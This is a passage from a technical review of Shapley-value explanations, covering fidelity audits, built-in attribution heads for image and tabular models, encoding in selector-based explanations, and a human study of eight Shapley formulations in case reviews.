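| Model and explainer | 3 removed | 10 removed | 41 removed | 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.858 | 0.792 | 0.762 | 0.757 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.875 | 0.811 | 0.775 | 0.757 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
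| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |

For XGBoost, fidelity is about 0.620 whether 3 or 82 features are removed. Ralinirina and colleagues conclude that the model is so overconfident that fidelity can no longer be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Another possibility is that XGBoost relies on very few features and both explainers rank them in the top three, so removing more adds nothing. The paper does not report a control in which three random features are removed, which would help to decide between these interpretations. If removing random features changed the predictions by the same amount, the test would be uninformative, but if it changed them very little, the rankings would be good.

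The paper also interprets its formula backwards. The formula gives a fidelity of 1 when removing the top features leaves the prediction unchanged, but the paper describes a value near 1 as a sign that the prediction changes noticeably. The 0.620 for XGBoost therefore means that the prediction changed by 38% on average.

For the neural network, removing SHAP's top three features changed the prediction by 16% on average, while removing LIME's top three changed it by 1.6%. LIME got the higher fidelity score even though SHAP found the more influential features.

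The error carries over into the audit's Trust Score, which is the average of fidelity and robustness. Robustness measures how little an explanation changes when the team adds small random noise to the input. The neural network's Trust Score is 0.812 with LIME and 0.729 with SHAP. Subtracting fidelity from 1, so that a larger change in the prediction counts as better, would put SHAP ahead, with scores of about 0.47 for SHAP and 0.43 for LIME.

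The robustness half of the score can also be high for an empty explanation. For some records, SHAP gave every XGBoost feature an attribution of zero. The team added a tiny constant to each attribution to make the calculation work, so these explanations became equal attributions for all 83 features. If the attributions are also all zero after the noise is added, the two explanations are identical and count as perfectly robust. This may partly explain why SHAP on XGBoost had the highest robustness in the audit, at 0.978.

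## How do attribution heads for images compare with post-hoc methods?

A vision transformer processes pieces of an image much as a language model processes words. It typically cuts a picture into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches, and an attribution gives each patch a score. Because 196 patches form about 10⁵⁹ coalitions, nobody can calculate exact Shapley values for an ordinary network by running it on every one.

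Good estimates of Shapley values for images are possible but slow to compute. Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 model runs to converge for a vision transformer. Jethani and colleagues call true Shapley values computationally infeasible for images, so they instead use tests that remove or restore the top-scoring regions. Most comparisons of image attributions use such tests, although the results also depend on how the model reacts to missing patches.

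### A vision model that adds up patch scores

*Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization* (Fan, Yang and Ma, 2026) fine-tunes large pretrained image models with much the same loss as ViaSHAP. The encoder turns each of an image's 196 patches into a list of 768 numbers, and the head turns each list into one score per class. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that makes 196,000 scores per image. A class's logit is the sum of its scores over all patches.

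For the Shapley loss, training draws a coalition of patches and runs the same network on a copy of the image that contains only those patches. It then compares two sums over the patches in the coalition, one with their scores from the masked copy and one with their scores from the complete image:

$$\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x^S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\Bigr)^2$$

The first sum is the model's output for the coalition, so this is the Shapley loss with an output of zero for the empty coalition. ViaSHAP has to learn to output that zero, but here it is automatic because an image without patches has no scores to add.

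The transformer version removes the hidden patches from the input, which works because a transformer accepts any number of patches. A convolutional network needs a complete grid, so the version based on ResNet-50 sets the hidden patches to zero and then leaves out the scores at those positions. Anyone computing reference values for this version would have to leave out the same scores, or the values would describe a different value function.

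On ImageNet, the transformer version classified 76.8% of images correctly, compared with 75.0% for the plain vision transformer. The ResNet-50 version reached 76.3%, compared with 75.3%. Fan and colleagues credit the Shapley loss with these gains, but their models started from pretrained weights and then trained further, so the additional training could also explain them.

The transformer version takes no more computation per prediction than the plain one. The ResNet-50 version takes about 60% more, because it needs a finer grid of features. HarsanyiNet, whose structure guarantees exact Shapley values, reached only 67.1%, which suggests that its restrictions hurt its performance on a task of this size.

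### The ImageNet comparison

Fan and colleagues tested the explanations by altering the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the average drop in the model's confidence, called the area over the perturbation curve. They also report SaCo, a coefficient that measures how well the scores of ten groups of pixels match the groups' actual effects on the prediction. Higher values are better for both measures.

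| Model explained | Source of the scores | Accuracy (%) | Area over the curve | SaCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vision transformer | ViT-Shapley | 75.0 | 0.676 | 0.410 |
| Plain vision transformer | TokenTM | 75.0 | 0.755 | 0.483 |
| Plain ResNet-50 | FastSHAP | 75.3 | 0.683 | 0.320 |
| BagNet | Built in | 63.5 | 0.794 | 0.512 |
| HarsanyiNet | Built in | 67.1 | 0.798 | 0.515 |
| Fan and colleagues, transformer | Built in | 76.8 | 0.803 | 0.520 |
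| Fan and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Built in | 76.3 | 0.806 | 0.519 |

ViT-Shapley is a separate explainer for vision transformers, and TokenTM is a post-hoc method based on attention. Both explain the plain transformer, while each built-in method explains its own network. The gap between 0.803 and 0.676 therefore reflects both how well the scores rank the pixels and how quickly each model loses confidence when pixels change. A model whose confidence drops sharply after any small change would get a high result even with random scores. Testing a random ranking on each model would show how much of the gap comes from the model, but the comparison doesn't include this test.

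The HarsanyiNet row shows why the test can't be used to measure agreement with Shapley values. HarsanyiNet's scores are already exact for the positions in its feature map, so another head can't beat them by being closer to the Shapley values. The lead of 0.005 must have some other cause, possibly chance, since the table gives no margins of error.

BagNet also scores 0.794 without training towards Shapley values, possibly because it classifies small regions separately and combines the results. Its prediction is then close to a sum of local contributions, so removing the largest ones lowers it predictably.

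Fan and colleagues also turned the scores into outlines of the main object and compared these with outlines from a segmentation dataset. Their transformer labelled 83.8% of pixels correctly, compared with 77.5% for ViT-Shapley. Covert and colleagues had avoided this kind of test because it measures what a model should rely on instead of what it does rely on. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, a correct explanation would highlight the snow and get a poor segmentation score.

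The same design works for CLIP models, which match images with text. A patch's score is its similarity to the text, and the sum of the scores measures how well the image matches the text. On the MS COCO dataset, the fine-tuned model ranked the right image first for 42.1% of captions, compared with 42.2% for the original. The fine-tuned model's patch scores did better on insertion and deletion than those of eight other methods, but most of those are post-hoc, so differences between the models may again contribute to the gap.

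### Two explanations of one model

Alkhatib and colleagues compared ViaSHAP and FastSHAP on the same image models. They trained ViaSHAP versions of three networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, using four masks per image, and then trained FastSHAP to explain each finished network.

For each explanation, they removed the top-scoring half of the features (exclusion) or kept only that half (inclusion), then measured the network's accuracy. A good ranking should give low accuracy under exclusion and high accuracy under inclusion.

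| Network | Exclusion, head | Exclusion, FastSHAP | Inclusion, head | Inclusion, FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.988 | 0.978 |
| ResNet18 | 0.611 | 0.755 | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| ResNet50 | 0.554 | 0.778 | 0.997 | 0.978 |

The paper labels these figures as areas under a curve, but the confidence intervals match those for proportions of 1,000 images. The 0.611 for ResNet18 therefore probably means its prediction stayed the same for 611 of the 1,000 images. The head's scores did better in all six comparisons, and the 95% intervals overlap only for inclusion with U-Net.

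This is stronger evidence for a built-in head than the ImageNet table is, because both explanations apply to the same network. Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that ViaSHAP's Shapley values are more accurate, but the test can't show this because its result depends only on which features are in the top half, not on the size of the scores or the order within each half. Chen and colleagues also note in the HarsanyiNet paper that exact Shapley values don't rank first on every evaluation measure.

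Such a conclusion can be unreliable, as an earlier result from Jethani and colleagues shows. They ran FastSHAP and KernelSHAP on the same surrogate, so both methods estimated the same Shapley values, but the exclusion and inclusion tests ranked their estimates in opposite orders. On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP did better on exclusion, with an area under the curve of 0.42 compared with 0.54 for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP did better on inclusion, with 0.86 compared with 0.78 for FastSHAP.

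As in the tabular comparison, FastSHAP explained only networks that ViaSHAP had trained, not ordinary ones.

### Does ViT-Shapley explain the right model?

Covert and colleagues developed ViT-Shapley to explain trained vision transformers. They hide a patch by blocking the attention connections that carry its information to the rest of the network, which has the same effect as deleting it.

In the first test, on ordinary classifiers, predictions stayed close to those for complete images when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but diverged as more were removed. This is a serious problem for Shapley values, because about 60% of the coalitions drawn from the Shapley kernel hide more than a quarter of the patches.

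Like FastSHAP, ViT-Shapley explains a surrogate model, in this case a copy of the classifier fine-tuned on randomly masked images. Training the explainer for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, took about 19 hours on two graphics cards. The explainer was as accurate as KernelSHAP with about 120,000 model runs per image.

Fan and colleagues object that ViT-Shapley and FastSHAP explain the surrogate rather than the original model. This describes the method accurately, since the scores add up to the surrogate's output, which can differ from the original model's output on a complete image.

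The difference between the surrogate and the original model may affect which method scores better. Covert and colleagues ran their deletion test on the surrogate. On ImageNette, ViT-Shapley scored 0.691 and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers scored 0.779 (lower is better). Fan and colleagues tested the same two methods on the plain transformer, where relevance propagation did better, with an area over the curve of 0.715 to ViT-Shapley's 0.676. This reversal would make sense if ViT-Shapley described the surrogate better than the original. But the two studies also used different datasets and changed the images in different ways, so the surrogate may not be the cause.

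The developers of the two explainers give two more reasons for using a surrogate, besides the unreliable predictions on masked images. Training is much faster because a surrogate needs only one run per coalition, while marginal expectation averages over many runs. The resulting scores also reflect the information each patch provides, not just how the model's formula responds when a value changes.

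Preferring such scores means choosing conditional expectation as the value function. If the surrogate is ideal, the scores are the original model's conditional Shapley values, so they do explain that model. A real surrogate is only an approximation, and a fair version of the objection would be about the size of its error.

A surrogate is also unnecessary if the classifier was trained on masked images from the start. Covert and colleagues repeated their tests on such a classifier, with the explainer learning that classifier's Shapley values directly, and got similar results.

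The model from Fan and colleagues doesn't explain the original transformer either, because fine-tuning turns the transformer into a different model. Its advantage is that it explains the same model that makes the predictions. A user of ViT-Shapley could get the same advantage by predicting with the surrogate. But someone who must explain a classifier already in use, such as a hospital with an approved diagnostic system, may not be able to replace it, and a post-hoc explainer at least lets them keep it.

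The two approaches also differ in what their outputs for masked images mean. The surrogate learns to make the best possible prediction from the visible patches. The model from Fan and colleagues, like ViaSHAP, only has to make its output for a masked image match a sum of scores, so its Shapley values may be a poor measure of how informative the patches are.

### Comparing an image head with Shapley values directly

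A few studies have made this comparison, but each has limits. Chen and colleagues checked HarsanyiNet on 12 positions per image and left all other positions visible, so their check covers a small part of the foreground against an intact background.

*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) scores a transformer's built-in patch attributions against KernelSHAP estimates for the whole image, each made from only 500 masked copies. When the researchers ran KernelSHAP again on the same model, the top ten patches from the two runs had an overlap of 0.211 (shared patches divided by distinct patches across both lists). That is only three or four shared patches out of ten, so even a perfect head could score poorly against this reference.

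Fan and colleagues analyse the errors in their Shapley estimates in an appendix, but they base their main claims about explanation quality on the faithfulness and segmentation tests. No study seems to have used exact Shapley values for a whole image to compare this kind of image head with post-hoc methods.

Better reference values can be computed. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) used KernelSHAP with a million samples to check the accuracy of separate explainers. Exact values can also be computed if the image is divided into fewer parts. Fumagalli and colleagues grouped the patches of a vision transformer into a 4-by-4 grid, and *SVARM-IQ* (2024) used grids of 3 by 3 and 4 by 4. Sixteen blocks form 65,536 coalitions, fewer than the runs KernelSHAP needs to converge on 196 patches. Both studies used the exact values to test sampling methods, but these values would work equally well for testing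 an attribution head.

The head would need one score per block, because the sum of a block's patch scores can differ from the block's own Shapley value. Suppose three patches add 3 to the output only when all three are visible, so each has a Shapley value of 1. If two belong to the same block and the third to another, the two blocks share the 3 equally and get 1.5 each, but the patch scores add up to 2 and 1. The sums are correct if patches interact only in pairs, which is a risky assumption for a vision transformer. A fair test would therefore train the head on the coarse grid, hiding or showing each block as a whole.

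## Can a built-in explanation score well and still misreport the model?

An explanation can score well by encoding the answer in its choice of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example using handwritten digits and L2X, a method that trains two networks. The selector receives the whole image and picks the pixels that count as the explanation. The predictor receives only those pixels and predicts the digit. With one pixel per image, the predictor was right 96% of the time.

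A single pixel can't show which digit an image contains. The selector had learned to recognise the digit and pick a pixel in a particular place for each one, and the predictor had learned which digit each place stood for. Researchers call this encoding, and it means a user can't learn from the pixel what made the image a 3 or an 8.

### How a selection can carry the answer

Methods like L2X train one network to select features and another to predict the label from them. Both are trained to make accurate predictions from few features, which favours selections that encode the label in which features are picked. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of features never picks more than one.

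Encoding can also hide only some of the features that matter. Suppose a network predicts whether a patient with chest pain is at high or low risk. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, determines which other test is relevant. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan gives the right answer 90% of the time and a chest X-ray is uninformative. If troponin is normal, the X-ray is right 90% of the time and the scan is uninformative. Each of the three tests is positive for half of the patients, independently of the others. The records also include height and hair colour, which are irrelevant.

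The table compares four ways of selecting features to explain the prediction:

| Features selected | Accuracy of a new model trained on the selection | Accuracy of a new model trained on the rest | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height if high risk is likely, otherwise hair colour | 90% | 90% | −0.69 | −8.05 |
| The relevant test only | 90% | 50% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always the scan | 70% | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
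| Troponin and the relevant test | 90% | 50% | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The example has the same structure as one in Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They define an explanation as encoding if knowing which features it selected helps predict the label, even for someone who already knows the values of those features.

Height and hair colour clearly meet this definition, but so does selecting only the relevant test. A positive scan alone predicts high risk with 70% accuracy, because it is right 90% of the time for the half of patients with abnormal troponin and 50% of the time for the rest. The explanation selects the scan only when troponin is abnormal, so knowing that the scan was selected raises the accuracy to 90%. The user sees only the scan and never learns that troponin mattered. Selecting troponin as well solves the problem.

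### Which tests detect encoding

Training a new model on the selected features can't detect encoding, because the new model learns the code too. ROAR, which retrains on the remaining features, exposes the height and hair colour code because accuracy stays at 90%. But it gives the best possible score to an explanation that selects only the relevant test, because the other test and troponin together give no information about the risk. Puli and colleagues prove that both ROAR and a similar evaluation called FRESH can give an encoding explanation their best score.

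Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X, which scores a selector's explanations using a predictor trained on random subsets of features. Because this predictor isn't trained on the selector's choices, it can't learn to infer the label from which features were selected. On the digits, L2X's accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, close to chance, when EVAL-X was used to score it.

The EVAL-X scores in the table are the average log probability assigned to the correct label, so values closer to zero are better. Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible score always belongs to an explanation that does not encode. This is no longer guaranteed when explanations have to be short. If only one feature is allowed, the relevant test scores better than the scan (−0.44 versus −0.61), although only the relevant test encodes.

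Jethani and colleagues also developed REAL-X, which trains a selector against this kind of independent predictor. In a simulation, Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to selecting one feature. On at least 80% of inputs, it omitted the feature that determined which other feature was relevant. It did the same on every image in a similar test with photographs of cats and dogs.

STRIPE-X, the test proposed by Puli and colleagues, starts from the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for the information in the choice of features. With a large enough penalty, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. In the example, guessing scores −0.69, so any lower score indicates encoding. In practice, the test relies on several probabilities estimated with trained models, and errors in those estimates can change the result.

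### Can an additive head do the same?

An attribution head could use the height and hair colour code without selecting anything. A 90% probability corresponds to a logit of about 2.2. The head could give height a score of 2.2 for high-risk patients and hair colour a score of −2.2 for low-risk patients, with every other score set to zero in each case. The predictions would be as accurate as possible, and the scores would add up to them. Jethani and colleagues warn of the same problem in networks that output the coefficients of a new linear model for each input.

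Training gives a head less incentive than a selector to learn such a code, because it usually doesn't reward short explanations. ShapPFN's head still ranked features fairly well without its Shapley loss. But nothing in the architecture prevents encoding, and a penalty that pushes most scores to zero could restore the incentive.

### What a Shapley loss rules out

A Shapley loss penalises this code because it compares the scores with the network's outputs on masked inputs. In the coalition that contains only hair colour, all brown-haired patients have the same masked input, so the network must give them the same output. But the code gives brown hair a score of −2.2 for low-risk patients and 0 for high-risk ones. If half of the brown-haired patients are at low risk, the best single output is −1.1, which leaves a squared difference of 1.21 between score and output for each of them.

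The coalition of troponin, scan and X-ray creates another conflict, because it contains all the medical information but its three scores add up to zero. If the network still predicts correctly from these features, its output differs from the sum of the scores by 2.2. To close that gap, the network would have to output zero whenever height and hair colour are absent.

The loss does not prevent a network from behaving this way on masked inputs. Suppose a simpler network uses only the scan and height. It outputs 2.2 for a positive scan at any real height, but zero if either feature is replaced with its baseline. The exact Shapley values are 1.1 each for the scan and height, and a head that outputs them matches its reference perfectly. But changing a patient's height from 160 to 180 centimetres would never change the prediction.

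Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this network, because the interaction between the scan and height gives it a Shapley loss of 1.21, while a network that ignores height can make the same predictions with a loss of zero. But a developer who wanted to mislead users could accept the higher loss.

Training also applies the Shapley loss only to the training examples and their masked copies. SASANet's results on shifted data showed that a head can be much less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Good average agreement is therefore weak evidence that the head's explanation is accurate for an unusual patient, and it would be safer to calculate new reference values for that patient.

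### Self-explaining neural networks

A self-explaining neural network writes its prediction as a sum of learned terms, each with its own coefficient:

$$f(x)=\sum_i\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

Here h might measure how strongly an image contains an object, and θ is that object's weight in this prediction. In self-attributing networks, each h depends only on a known group of features, but θ can depend on the whole input, so it can carry information from outside the group.

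*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a network of this kind for images and text. The network selects up to 20 groups of features, each containing a fifth of the input. An existing classifier with fixed parameters makes a separate prediction from each group, and the weighted sum of these predictions is the final prediction.

The team measured fidelity as how closely the summed explanation matches the model's prediction. Every self-attributing network gets a perfect score by construction. But on ImageNet-S, a set of labelled photographs, these networks' insertion scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.93, so perfect fidelity is weak evidence that the top-scoring features drive the prediction.

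Insertion and deletion scores are also hard to interpret without accuracy. XDNN, a network in the comparison, had the second-best deletion score (0.21) but misclassified 87% of the images. Its confidence was probably low before anything was removed. Sum-of-Parts had the best insertion score (0.93) and deletion score (0.11), but it misclassified 27% of the images, compared with 10% for the original classifier.

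To check for encoding, the team trained another network to predict the class from the shape and position of the groups, without the pixels. Its accuracy was 0.10% for Sum-of-Parts, no better than chance, and 13.4% for groups selected by one gradient-based method.

A high result on this test does not prove encoding, because a group that follows the outline of a beagle can reveal the class without encoding it. Encoding can also be present when the result is at chance. In the chest-pain example, the explanation's choice between the scan and the X-ray does not by itself predict the risk, so the test would miss the hidden use of troponin.

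### Attention weights

Transformers combine information from different parts of the input using attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 for each position that receives information. A part's effect on the output depends on both its weight and the information that the weight multiplies, so a large weight is not a reliable sign of importance, though people often treat it as one. Suppose a model gives one part of the input a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, and their contents are 0.1 and 3. Their contributions are 0.08 and 0.6, so the part with the smaller weight contributes more.

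*Ring-based Spatial Transformer* (2026), a city planning case study, describes a model that predicts pedestrian flow from the buildings around a location. The zone within 100 metres had the highest attention weight, but its features had small SHAP values. The researchers do not know why, but suggest that attention shows how much the model refers to each zone, while SHAP measures how much the zone contributes to the prediction.

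Shapley values computed from attention can still misreport the model. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) defines several value functions from attention weights combined with gradients. For one of these functions, the Shapley values are the original attention-based scores multiplied by a constant. They are the correct Shapley values for that function, but they describe the model's predictions only if information reaches the output mainly through attention.

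### Self-explainable graph networks

Graph networks process objects and the connections between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a self-explainable version, an extractor scores the nodes and selects part of the graph, and a classifier makes the prediction from that part. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that this design can encode the answer just as L2X did.

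In their example, a graph belongs to the positive class if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node for the positive class and the green node for the negative one. The classifier only has to recognise the selected node's colour, so it is always right, but the explanations never include a red or blue node.

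The team trained three types of network to give such explanations on four datasets. For GSAT, one of these types, this cost at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. The team then checked how often various tests rejected its explanations. All should have been rejected, so higher percentages are better:

| Dataset | Keep only the explanation | Remove the explanation | Replace the rest with another graph's | Remove random connections outside it | EST |
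|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12% | 15% | 3% | 11% | 49% |
| Handwritten digits | 65% | 38% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 21% | 5% | 99% | 70% | 94% |
| Film reviews | 51% | 19% | 7% | 14% | 62% |

Removing connections rarely exposes the code on the coloured graphs because the class depends on the number of nodes, not on how they connect. EST, the team's own test, keeps the explanation and removes other parts of the graph in many different ways. If any removal changes the prediction, something outside the explanation must matter. In the example, removing enough blue nodes from a positive graph makes the extractor switch from violet to green. EST can also reject faithful explanations, because removing parts of a graph may change the prediction for other reasons.

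Encoding also appeared without deliberate manipulation, under ordinary training with settings that favoured small explanations. A network called SMGNN classified 87% of handwritten digits correctly while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected over 99% of its explanations. GSAT highlighted the digits themselves, and EST rejected only 2% of its explanations. On film reviews, GSAT selected the entire text. EST rejected none of these explanations because they left nothing out, but they didn't show which words mattered.

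### A wrong report or a different quantity?

A low faithfulness score does not always mean that an explanation is wrong. Suppose a graph network detects whether a graph contains at least one red node, and a graph contains five. Showing one red node is enough to justify the prediction. But removing that node doesn't change the prediction, because four others remain, so the explanation gets the worst score on a test of whether it is necessary. Shapley values would divide the credit equally among all five nodes.

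*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that minimal explanations of this kind can have zero faithfulness on some tasks. These explanations contain the smallest part of the graph that supports the class, while faithfulness tests measure whether an explanation includes everything that caused the prediction. An explanation consisting of one red node correctly identifies the smallest supporting part, and would mislead only a reader who took that node for the full cause of the prediction.

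Green and violet nodes are different because they don't support the class at all. Without the code, they give no information about whether blue nodes outnumber red ones, so they fail even as minimal explanations. Attention weights are harder to judge because they accurately show how a layer combines information, and the mistake is treating them as contributions to the prediction. An attribution head trained with a Shapley loss is specifically meant to estimate the Shapley values for its own value function, so a large gap from those values counts as an error.

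### Language models' ratings of their own features

A language model can also explain a prediction by rating its inputs in words. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues tested four small open models on bankruptcy, loan repayment and licence expiry, using 12 to 20 numerical features per task. They asked each model whether a feature's impact was positive, neutral or negative, and compared the answer with how the model's own SHAP values changed as the feature increased. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 50% across the models, and from 29% to 57% when the models also had to give a reason, compared with 33% by chance. But the question was about the feature's impact on the task, not on the model's own prediction, so a model could answer correctly and still disagree with its SHAP values. The SHAP values were also rough, estimated from only four feature orderings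 per prediction. Newer models have done better on a related test without Shapley values. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked the three features it cited, and on one task this ranking correlated at 0.71 with how necessary the features were for its answer.

### Models that mislead the reference

Reference Shapley values can also mislead if someone designs the model to hide what it does. Such a model can apply a biased rule to realistic inputs and a harmless one to everything else. Explainers that replace features run the model on many unrealistic inputs, so they partly describe the harmless rule. According to Azzolin and colleagues, studies since 2019 have shown that explanations can be manipulated without detection, though most of this work covers post-hoc methods on images and tables.

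The moving company from the earlier example could do this. Its model scores applicants by sex alone, and the company can choose any output for a woman who lifts well, because no real applicant is affected. A rejected woman scores 0.9 below the average, and her exact marginal Shapley values are:

| Output for a woman who lifts well | Being a woman | Not lifting well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
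| 1 | −0.65 | −0.25 |
| 3.6 | 0 | −0.90 |

When the output is 3.6, the explanation attributes her rejection entirely to lifting, although sex alone determines every real applicant's score. If scores cannot exceed 1, the company can hide only part of the effect of sex this way. Models with more features have more unrealistic combinations of feature values to exploit.

An attribution head that learned these values perfectly would agree with the reference and repeat the same false reason.

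Her conditional Shapley values, which use only realistic inputs, are −0.85 for being a woman and −0.05 for not lifting well, whatever output the company chooses. An auditor could also compare two realistic applicants, a man and a woman who are both poor lifters. The model gives the man 1 and the woman 0.

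## Do fidelity scores predict whether explanations help people?

Even exact Shapley values are of little practical use if people make the same decisions without them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, tested eight formulations of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants. None reliably improved decisions, though several made participants more confident. Standard measures such as insertion and sparsity did not predict which explanations participants found clear.

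### How the audit worked

The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, loan applications, home-equity credit, income and card fraud, with 6 to 54 features each. Five participants were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning or Shapley values well.

For each case, the screen showed a risk score from a logistic regression or from LightGBM, a decision-tree method. The explanation was a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, with short sentences generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could also look up the raw data. They chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Each participant saw several formulations, assigned at random and without labels. Some cases had no explanation, as a control.

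The formulations differ in how they fill in absent features. Four of them are baseline replacement with zero, baseline replacement with the mean, marginal expectation and conditional expectation. The other four are less common:

- Uniform: every value within a fixed range is equally likely.
- Joint-marginal: each absent feature gets a separately drawn value, which also breaks the correlations among the absent features.
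- Filtered conditional: the values come only from rows for which the model's output falls within a chosen range.
- Counterfactual: the values come from altered versions of the case that lead to a different prediction.

### Why every formulation had its own explainer

Software for Shapley values often ties a value function to one algorithm, so comparing two packages mixes differences in what the values mean with differences in sampling error. To avoid this, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each formulation, all with the same type of network, a FastSHAP-style loss and four coalitions per example. This also made the explanations fast enough for fraud review, where they must appear within milliseconds.

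The team then compared each explainer with KernelSHAP, run with many samples and the same value function. Recall@k is the top-k overlap between the two. The paper gives the mean squared error only as an average rank among the eight explainers, where 1 is the most accurate:

| Formulation | Recall@1 | Recall@3 | Recall@5 | Error rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 3.41 |
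| Mean baseline | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 3.46 |
| Uniform | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 5.00 |
| Marginal | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3.57 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 3.15 |
| Conditional | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 6.24 |
| Counterfactual | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 7.46 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 3.73 |

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the explanations differ because of their formulations, not because of approximation error. This is reasonable for the six formulations with a Recall@1 of at least 0.80. But the counterfactual explainer and KernelSHAP disagreed about the top feature in almost half of the cases, and the conditional explainer did so in more than a third. Participants may therefore have been judging rough approximations of these two formulations, though some of the disagreement may be noise in the references, since conditional expectations are hard to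 estimate.

### Decisions, confidence and clarity

The paper reports most effects on people as odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and a ratio of 1 means no change. Accuracy and confidence are compared with having no explanation, and clarity with the average across all explanations. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors. Lower is better for deletion and sparsity rank, and higher is better for insertion.

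| Formulation | Deletion | Insertion | Sparsity rank | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 3.97 | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) |
| Mean baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 4.39 | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 5.25 | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |
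| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 4.40 | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 4.98 | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 5.68 | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) |
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 5.17 | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) |
| Filtered conditional | 0.18 | 0.95 | 2.15 | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) |

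Four of the accuracy ratios are above 1 and four are below, and every interval includes 1, so the audit provides no evidence of a benefit. But the intervals are too wide to rule out a gain or loss of several percentage points. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the joint-marginal result would correspond to about 83% with one (interval 76% to 87%).

Explanations didn't save time either. No formulation shortened the median review, and the zero baseline lengthened it by 16%.

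All eight confidence ratios are above 1, but only four of the intervals exclude 1. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see higher confidence with unchanged accuracy as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Their results are consistent with that but don't show it directly. A direct test would check whether explanations make people follow the model more often when it is wrong. If explanations made people follow the model more often in general, accuracy would rise on cases where the model is right and fall where it is wrong, and the two effects could cancel out.

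### Fidelity measures and clarity

The zero baseline had the best deletion score and tied for the best Recall@1, but participants found it the least clear. The filtered conditional formulation had the best insertion score and the sparsest explanations, but participants found it the second least clear. They found joint-marginal explanations the clearest, although these tied for the lowest insertion score.

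Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also analysed individual cases, allowing for case difficulty and participants' experience. None of the standard measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. They conclude that the measures are useful for debugging but can't replace studies of how people behave.

That conclusion holds for clarity and confidence in this setting. The case-level analysis did not test whether the measures predict correct decisions, which is the more important question. The interface also showed participants only four features, so a more accurate score for the fifth or tenth feature could not affect them.

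The audit varied the formulation and not the accuracy of the explainer, so it also can't show that accurate Shapley values are useless. Recall@1 and clarity have a Spearman correlation of −0.85 across the eight formulations, but each formulation also measures something different, so the correlation doesn't show that inaccurate explanations are clearer. A proper test would keep one formulation and show some participants converged KernelSHAP values and others a deliberately poor estimate. None of the models had an attribution head, so the results apply to attribution heads only indirectly.

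### An experiment that varied correctness

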